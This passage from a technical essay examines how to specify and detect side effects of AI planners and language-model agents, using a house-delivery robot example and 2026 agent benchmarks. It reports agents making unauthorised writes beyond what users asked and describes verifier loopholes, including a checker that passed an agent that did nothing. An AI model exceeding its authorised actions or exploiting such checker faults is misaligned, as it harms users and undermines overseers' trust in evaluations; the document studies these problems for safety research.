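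Other benchmarks from 2026 vary the rule. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 cases from business workflows such as retail returns and insurance claims. It compares the final database with a *golden state*, a complete description of the correct database, which detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects. A golden state leaves no doubt about what is allowed, but if a task has two acceptable outcomes, its author must write two golden states or reject one outcome. *ClawsBench* (2026) uses the same before-and-after comparison but gives partial credit and deducts safety penalties, which makes some clauses soft.

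That choice matters if someone uses the score to train an agent, and *ClawsBench* notes that one agent's scored runs can help train another. Pysklo and colleagues give a task no credit after an unexpected change, however much of the work the agent has completed. This suits an exam, but as a reward it has the weakness of any all-or-nothing formula, which is that it doesn't distinguish a nearly successful run from one that achieved little.

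#### Pass rates

Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on 224 tasks. Without documentation for the interfaces, the models passed between 29 per cent (Llama 4 Scout) and 76 per cent (DeepSeek V3.2) of the tasks. On AppWorld's public leaderboard, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld* page, an agent using GPT-4 Turbo passed 18 per cent of the tasks and one using Qwen3-14B passed 73 per cent. These models are older, so the figures don't indicate how the strongest current ones would perform.

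Pass rates are also poor evidence about side effects, because they combine two kinds of failure. An agent fails if it never finds the right calendar, but it also fails if it creates the event correctly and deletes another event by mistake. A benchmark has to report the two kinds separately to show how often agents cause side effects.

### What a before-and-after comparison misses

#### Temporary changes

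If an agent makes a private folder public, copies a file out of it, and then makes the folder private again, the folder's record can look the same before and after. Any restoration clause allows this, and the counts of changed facts in the planning experiments would miss it too.

Klassen and McIlraith considered a similar case, in which someone leaves the front door open while shopping and shuts it on returning. They suggested adding up the distance from the starting state over every step of the plan:

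$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(s_i, s_0)$$

sᵢ is the state after step i, and k is the number of steps. A door that stays open for 30 steps then adds 30 to the total instead of 0. Computing such plans was left to future work.

Like the earlier count of temporary changes, the sum used alone gives the robot no reason to shut the study door at the end. Klassen and McIlraith also mention using the sum only to choose between plans whose final states are equally close to the start, which avoids this flaw.

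#### Effects outside the database

Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications, analytics and caching out of their copies of the applications because the agent can't observe them. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can use an interface, but it removes effects that people notice. If an agent moves a meeting with 40 guests to the wrong day and then moves it back, the calendar ends up as it was, but in a real office each guest may have received two messages and some may have rearranged their plans. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses other checks alongside its database comparison, for requirements that the database alone can't establish.

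#### Faults in the checker

*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) found a serious fault in a benchmark that scores language-model agents by comparing the database after a run with the correct final state. To work out the correct state, the benchmark's scoring function resets the database and replays a reference solution, but it doesn't restore what the agent left behind. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own program, which never reads the database again. But a separate program that scores the run afterwards reads the reference solution's result and treats it as the agent's. In a test of the faulty version, an agent that changed nothing and only said goodbye passed the database check.

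A specification writer can test a specification by running an agent that does nothing, which should satisfy every inertia clause and fail the task. A second test is to add one unwanted change to a passing run and see whether the checker rejects it. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* reports a systematic search for side effects that checkers fail to reject, covering 48 tasks from AppWorld and 39 from WorkArena, a set of browser tasks in business software. The method requires a starting state that can be reset, a reference solution that passes, and a way to observe the side effect without relying on the checker.

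### Checking every write

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a different approach and checks what the agent did instead of what it left behind. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks involving emails, calendar events and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the writes (changes to stored data or outgoing messages) that the user has authorised. A program extracts every successful write from the log of the run and computes

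$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

W(τ) is the set of writes in run τ. A_explicit contains the authorised writes, and A_implicit contains a few bookkeeping writes that are always allowed. Any write in W(τ) that is in neither A_explicit nor A_implicit counts as collateral damage, even if the agent reverses it a moment later.

In LTL, this is a clause G ¬w for every unauthorised write w. Like the clause that forbade the robot to press the lamp switch, it covers only the agent's own actions, so it needs no baseline and colleagues' actions can't violate it. It also doesn't cover reads, so an agent that looks through private messages without changing anything passes.

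The tasks contain traps. In one, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket. In another, a user asks it to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two emails with that subject, so the agent should ask which one.

Eleven models released by early 2026 each attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agents made unauthorised writes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that met the user's goal. The second figure is easy to misread because 45 of the tasks have no goal conditions, so every run of them counts as meeting the goal. In these tasks the request is ambiguous, and the agent is supposed to ask a question before doing anything. They account for about three quarters of the runs that made unauthorised writes but were counted as meeting the goal.

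On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised write (95 per cent interval: 2.2 to 6.4 per cent). This is the better estimate of how often these agents did more than the user asked, but the tasks were designed to provoke such writes, and ordinary office work may provoke fewer.

Success rates also did not predict which models would stay within their permissions. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 88.1 and 87.6 per cent of runs, respectively, but made unauthorised writes in 7.5 and 23.9 per cent. Across all eleven models, the rate of unauthorised writes ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

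All these figures depend on which writes the benchmark counts. If it counts only writes visible outside the organisation, the overall rate halves to 7.6 per cent. Three people judged a sample of writes without knowing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 writes, and the majority matched the benchmark's verdict on 72 of them. They also agreed that the agent should have asked a question in 10 of 13 ambiguous tasks.

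*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested interventions on 115 of the tasks. An instruction to confirm before acting reduced unauthorised writes by 52 to 71 per cent in three models, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Having the agent write a structured preview of each change lowered task completion less, but it produced a statistically significant reduction in unauthorised writes only in Qwen 3.5 Plus.

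### What remains untested for LTL objectives

None of these experiments compares an agent trained on an LTL objective with the same agent trained on that objective plus inertia or reachability clauses. Klassen and colleagues used planners with a complete model, and goals that describe only the final state. The benchmarks test models that are already trained and apply the check after the run, so they can measure how often an agent violates a restoration clause, but not whether training on the clause would make violations rarer. The confirmation instruction comes closest to a controlled test of an added constraint, but it is an English sentence that the model may misread or ignore.

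A direct test could use the house example. The experimenter would train one group of agents on F cup and another on F cup with clauses for *door*, *lamp* and *vase*, using the same simulated houses and the same amount of training. The second group would probably violate the clauses less often, so it would be more useful to measure how often the cup still arrives, how often the agents interfere with residents, and what happens to things the clauses don't cover, such as the floor. The experimenter would therefore have to record facts outside the agents' vocabulary.

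Such an experiment should also include an agent that stands still. If the clauses make the reward so rare that the trained agents hardly move, they will leave the vase and the floor intact, and only comparing deliveries as well will show that they have learned nothing about avoiding side effects.

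## Side effects that no proposition describes

Plan C scratches the hall floor and plan D doesn't, but every rule so far has either accepted both plans or rejected both. Different clauses over the same four propositions wouldn't change this, because the truth of an LTL formula depends only on the trace, and both plans produce the same one.

### Same trace, same verdict

If two runs have the same length and give every proposition the same truth value at every step, they satisfy exactly the same LTL formulas. The proof goes through the ways of building a formula:

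- A single proposition has the same value at each step of both runs, by assumption.
- The values of ¬φ and φ ∧ ψ at a step depend only on φ and ψ at that step. If the runs agree on the parts, they agree on the whole.
- X φ depends on φ at the next step and on whether there is a next step.
- φ U ψ depends on φ and ψ at the current step and later ones.

F and G are shorthands for formulas of these kinds. By induction, the runs agree on every formula, however long.

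Lifting the trolley changes none of *cup*, *door*, *lamp* and *vase*, and plan D takes as many steps as plan C. The two plans therefore have the same trace, and no inertia clause over this vocabulary can rank D above C. If the effort of lifting takes half a point off plan D's score, then under the earlier scoring plan C gets 12 and plan D gets 11.5. Raising the penalty for a broken vase or an open door does not change this gap, since neither plan incurs those penalties. An agent that saves effort will therefore choose plan C and scratch the floor on every delivery.

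Minimal change accepts both plans because neither ends with a side effect that a proposition records. HyperLTL compares whole runs, but only through their traces, so plan C passes whenever plan D does.

Reachability clauses depend on a model, and a model with only these propositions represents the scratched and undamaged halls as the same state. Plans C and D both end in that state, so they get the same labels, which can be wrong. Suppose the scratch is deep enough to catch the trolley's wheel, so no further cup can reach the study. If the modeller has seen deliveries both succeed and fail from this state, the model will include both outcomes. EF requires only one future in which the delivery succeeds, so the next delivery counts as reachable even from the scratched hall, where it is impossible.

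To distinguish the plans, the author has to add something to the trace, such as a proposition *floor* that is true while the floor is unmarked, or a proposition for the action of dragging the trolley.

### How protection moves damage

Inertia clauses can leave the floor in a worse state than the task without them would. The table shows which plan the robot picks as the author adds clauses, if it minimizes steps first and effort second.

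| Clauses | Plan | Side effects over the vocabulary | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (5 steps) | *door*, *vase* | unmarked |
| Strict clause on *vase* | B (7 steps) | *door* | unmarked |
| The same, with a restoration clause on *door* | C (8 steps) | none | scratched |

The number of recorded side effects falls from two to none, but the last improvement to the specification also leads to a scratch on the floor. No proposition describes the scratch, so it isn't recorded, and anyone who judges the specification by that number will conclude that it now works perfectly.

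Suppose a hall has ten equally short routes, each of which damages a different object, and the author has written clauses protecting nine of them. If the planner breaks ties at random, the clauses increase how often it damages the tenth object from one delivery in ten to every delivery, without reducing the total number of objects damaged.

This may still be an improvement if the nine objects are valuable and the tenth is a doormat. If an eleventh route harmed nothing, the clauses would not have to shift damage to the tenth object, but the planner would have no reason to prefer that route to the tenth. The risk is greatest when protecting the listed objects takes space, time or effort, because the agent then leaves less for anything that no clause protects.

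### Missing, coarse and misread propositions

A specification can miss a harm because no proposition describes it, because a proposition is too coarse to capture it, or because a sensor reports the wrong value, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

The floor is a case of a missing proposition. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar describe a more public case in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, in which a self-driving car obeys traffic rules and yields to pedestrians but splashes them because it doesn't slow down for puddles. Its model has no term for wet pedestrians, so driving fast through the puddle is optimal.

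A coarse proposition has the same value in harmless and harmful states. If *vase* stays true until the vase shatters, the robot can chip the rim on every delivery without violating G vase. This is easier to overlook than a missing proposition because the specification already has a clause about the vase. Coarseness can also make a clause too strong. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road because their rule against hitting obstacles covered birds as well as walls. The developers later added the knowledge that a car can edge forward until the birds move.

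Sometimes one occurrence is acceptable and many are not. Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, in *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers*, consider a passenger who tolerates an occasional splash but not frequent ones, while the car's state doesn't include the number of splashes so far. LTL can handle a fixed limit without a counter in the state, provided that there is a proposition *splash*. The following clause allows at most two steps with a splash:

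$$\neg F\big(\mathit{splash} \land X F(\mathit{splash} \land X F\,\mathit{splash})\big)$$

In another case from Srivastava and colleagues, harm occurs when the car speeds through puddles for more than 25 per cent of the trip. No LTL formula expresses that condition for trips of unlimited length, because it requires comparing two counts that can grow without bound. They instead train a small automaton on trips that people have labelled with the severity of the harm, and the planner runs this automaton alongside its model.

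The third fault is recording the wrong value for a proposition. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that locked onto the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it mistook the hair for dust. A clause forbidding the robot to vacuum hair would have made no difference. The robot would have recorded *hair* as false, so the recorded trace would have satisfied the formula even though the actual events violated it.

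To identify the fault, a reviewer can ask a person who knows the definitions to look at the scene and write down the value of each proposition. If her values differ from the recorded ones, the sensor or classifier needs repair. If they match and she still objects to the result, the vocabulary needs a new proposition or a finer version of an old one.

### What the choice of propositions allows a formula to express

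The same-trace argument is the starting point of *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, which applies it to robots that may not know where they are. Its complete traces list the robot's state, action and observation at each step, and a task is any set of complete traces. A vocabulary keeps only part of this record. Let c be the function that discards the rest. A task T is *well-posed* under c if

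$$c^{-1}(c(T)) = T$$

No successful run of the task looks the same as a failed run after c discards the details that the vocabulary doesn't describe. LTL can express a task in a given vocabulary only if the task is well-posed for that vocabulary.

In the house example, suppose the complete traces record the floor's condition, and let T be "deliver the cup without scratching the floor". Plan D belongs to T and plan C doesn't, but c maps both to the same sequence over the four propositions. The set c⁻¹(c(T)) therefore contains plan C, so T isn't well-posed and no formula over this vocabulary expresses it.

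The paper compares three vocabularies. One describes the robot's true states, another its actions and observations, and the third its *information states*, the sets of positions it could be in given what it has done and observed. Two examples show that each of the first two can express something the other cannot.

For example, a robot without sensors might start in an unknown cell of a ten-cell corridor, where it can move left or right. Its task is to visit the leftmost cell, cell 1, at some point. The formula F x₁ expresses this task over states, but no formula over actions and observations can express it. A robot that starts in cell 1 and only moves right has visited cell 1, while one that starts in cell 2 and makes the same moves has not, even though their actions and observations are identical.

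A robot has a sensor that measures the distance to the left wall but reports it with a random sign. Its task is to receive a negative reading at some point, which shows that the sensor is noisy. A formula over observations expresses this task easily, but a formula over states can't, because the robot can pass through the same cells and receive only positive readings.

Formulas over actions and observations can express anything that formulas over information states can. If states and actions with observations each suffice on their own for a task, then information states do too. These two rules exclude three of the seven combinations in which at least one of the three vocabularies works, and the paper gives an example of each of the other four.

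The results concern what a formula can express, not how to find a plan, and they don't show how often practical tasks can't be expressed in a given vocabulary. They also can't be used to discover a harm that is absent from the complete traces, so the specification writer has to think of the floor before she can prove that the vocabulary omits it.

According to the paper, two formulas can look identical although their propositions refer to different things. This matters for any clause that depends on a sensor. In G vase, *vase* could mean that the vase is whole, or only that nothing the robot has observed rules this out. Under the second meaning, a robot can satisfy the clause by driving through the vase with its camera pointed elsewhere. If *vase* instead requires positive evidence that the vase is whole, the robot has to keep looking at it, which may stop it from delivering the cup. A specification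 should therefore state next to each proposition which meaning applies.

### Learning a penalty from feedback

A person can object to a result without saying which proposition was missing. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, used such objections to teach agents about harmful side effects that designers had left out of the agents' models. The agent starts with a model that is good enough for its task, collects feedback, learns a penalty for each action in each state, and plans again.

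The task has priority over the penalty, which reverses the order that Weld and Etzioni chose. The agent may reduce harm only within a *slack*, the amount by which its performance on the task may fall short of the best possible. To find the slack it needs, a program computes the best expected task reward V₁\*(s₀) from the starting state, disables every action with a side effect, and computes the best reward V̂₁\*(s₀) again:

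$$\delta = \left|V_1^*(s_0) - \hat V_1^*(s_0)\right|$$

If the second computation rules out every plan, harm is unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, which suits this order of priorities.

They tested the method in simulation on 15 × 15 grids. In one set of problems, the agent pushes a box to a goal, and pushing it over certain floor surfaces incurs a penalty of 10 for severe harm or 5 for mild harm. In the other, a car can drive fast or slowly, and driving fast through a puddle splashes water, which incurs the higher penalty if a pedestrian is near.

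Direct correction, where a supervisor stops the agent and names an acceptable action, needed the fewest samples. Asking for exact penalties in randomly chosen situations, or for strict approval of randomly chosen actions, reduced harm significantly after 500 answers. Lenient supervisors, who objected only to severe harm, taught the agent nothing about mild harm. Demonstrations were less reliable because the agent learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited. Where side effects were avoidable, avoiding all of them typically required slack of at most 15 per cent of the task's expected cost.

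That is a small sacrifice, but the experiment gave the agent the features that determined the harm, namely whether it was pushing the box and what surface it was on. In a further test, Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the surface from the agent's state, reasoning that it needs to know only about the box to do its task. The agent then learned less well and was worse at avoiding harm. The same happened when they removed the features for puddles and pedestrians from the car's state.

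Suppose a fifth of the floor is rug, and each push carries a penalty of 10 on the rug and none elsewhere. An agent that doesn't record the surface learns the average, a penalty of 2 for every push. If the direct route takes 20 pushes, five of them on the rug, and a detour takes 22 pushes with none on the rug, the true penalties are 50 and 0. The learned penalties are 40 and 44, which slightly strengthen the agent's preference for the shorter route, so it pushes the box over the rug.

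*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) assumes that side effects correlate with features the agent already has. Asking better questions doesn't remove this dependence on existing features. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot groups states with similar features, asks more questions in the groups where its predictions were wrong, and chooses between formats such as approval, correction and ranking based on how informative each is and how much effort it takes. In the paper's vase example, breaking a vase on carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard surface is severe. A robot without a feature for carpet can't learn that difference.

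Feedback has one advantage over clauses on propositions, because the penalty applies to an action in a state. If dragging the trolley and lifting it are separate actions, a resident can disapprove of dragging, and the robot will switch from plan C to plan D without any proposition for the floor. The LTL equivalent is G ¬drag. The disapproval and the formula are both too strict if dragging is harmless on the kitchen tiles and the robot doesn't know which floor it is on.

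Contradictory feedback can also be a sign that the vocabulary is missing a proposition. If a resident disapproves of dragging on Monday and approves of it on Tuesday, in what the robot records as the same state, either she has changed her mind or the states differ in something the vocabulary omits. Averaging her answers hides the contradiction, so the reviewer should compare the two scenes and look for a difference.

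#### Changing the house

When the agent's vocabulary can't describe a side effect, people can sometimes change the environment instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*. The agent computes a plan and shows sample runs to a person, who may then cover the rug, move the vase or block a route, and the agent plans again. In their box-pushing tests, the simulated person chose from 24 changes. After at most five sample runs, the chosen change avoided all side effects without worsening the agent's performance on its task. Learning from feedback failed in the same test, because the agent's state lacked the relevant features and the agent was not allowed to sacrifice any task performance to avoid side effects.

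In the house, a strip of carpet along the detour would make plan C harmless. The specification would be unchanged and still have no proposition for scratches, so the robot would scratch the floor again if somebody rolled up the carpet. The method also relies on someone to notice the scratch and predict where the robot will drive.

### Larger and learned vocabularies

The obvious remedy is to describe more of the world. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that planning models learned from data could help with this but also make incomplete goals more common. A person who writes both the model and the goal knows every proposition and has usually thought about how each should end up, but someone who states a goal for a learned model may not know which propositions it contains, or may misunderstand them. In their example, the user doesn't know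 how small an object has to be to satisfy the predicate *small*.

A general-purpose learned model, however, may include thousands of facts that nobody would write down for a delivery. A planner can then detect that a plan would change the floor before the robot carries it out, and either minimise such changes or ask someone about them. This works only if the learning algorithm keeps facts that are irrelevant to the task, so Klassen and colleagues call for more work on learning effects beyond those a particular goal requires. Their position paper reports no experiments, and the problems on which their planners had reduced side effects used handwritten models that already included the relevant propositions.

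A larger vocabulary also makes the inertia clauses more likely to block a task. Suppose each unmentioned proposition has a 1 per cent chance of needing to change in a given task, independently of the others. With three such propositions, about 97 per cent of tasks are compatible with a strict clause on each. With 100, the figure is 37 per cent, and with 1,000 it is about one task in 23,000. The author would then need exemptions for nearly every task, many of them for details such as the position of the robot's shadow.

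Those exemptions are harder to write if the propositions come from a learning algorithm, because they may have no names. A resident who can say whether the study door may stay open can't say whether proposition 417 may change. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar described finding representations that people can understand and answer questions about as largely an open problem. Each new proposition can also double the number of states, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that a larger state can make even the original task intractable to plan.

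Adding a proposition also doesn't help unless the model includes what changes it. Suppose the author adds *floor* and the clause G floor, but the model omits that dragging the trolley scratches the floor. The planner then predicts an unmarked floor for both plans and still picks C. The author has to edit the vocabulary, the action's effects and the objective together.

Given these drawbacks, it seems better to use a large vocabulary to look for side effects and a small one to forbid them. As with the database checks, a comparison after the run can't block the task, and whoever writes the specification can then add clauses only for the differences that someone objects to.

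### Replaying plans in a richer simulator

A reviewer can carry out that search with a simulator that represents much more than the specification does, such as the position of every object, the condition of surfaces and the noise level. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the plan that the planner chose, along with several others that satisfy the specification. Include plans with the same trace but different actions, such as C and D.
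2. Replay each plan in the simulator, and also run a robot that does nothing, with the same random events.
3. Compare the complete simulated states at every step, and list each difference from the do-nothing run that the specification's propositions don't register.
4. Show the list to the people affected. For each difference they object to, decide whether a proposition is missing or too coarse. To catch wrong readings, compute each existing proposition twice, from the simulator's true state and from a simulated sensor, and compare the values.
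5. Add the proposition, its effects in the model and a clause, then run the planner again and repeat the replay.

In the house, the first replay of plan C shows a mark on the floor and a lower battery charge. The residents object only to the mark. The author then adds the proposition *floor*, the effect of dragging on it, and the clause G floor. The planner switches to plan D, whose replay shows only a slightly lower battery charge. The second replay is necessary because each new clause can make the planner choose a plan that nobody has examined.

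This procedure can't find effects that the simulator omits. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar point out that designers build simulators too, so simulators also differ from the real environment. They say the problem of vacuum cleaners catching people's hair emerged only after the machines reached Asia. A simulated home would have revealed it only if somebody had thought to include a person sleeping on the floor. They also keep a public repository of side effects from news reports and scientific papers, which a reviewer can check for things that other designers forgot.

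A replay can miss slow damage even when the simulator includes it. If one delivery wears away a hundredth of a millimetre of varnish, the difference may be below the program's threshold, but a thousand deliveries would wear away all of the varnish. The reviewer should therefore replay a long series of deliveries as well as a single one. The comparison also only lists differences. Both the robot and the program can detect a scratch without any information that it is unwelcome, so the fourth step needs people.

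Residents can also catch things that neither the model nor the simulator contains. Klassen and colleagues discuss a method by Nguyen and colleagues in which the planner generates several different plans and the user picks one. A resident who has seen the trolley scratch a floor can choose plan D, although picking plans may take more effort than people can spare. She can choose D only if the planner offers it, and a planner that compares plans by their propositions treats C and D as the same plan and may show her only C.
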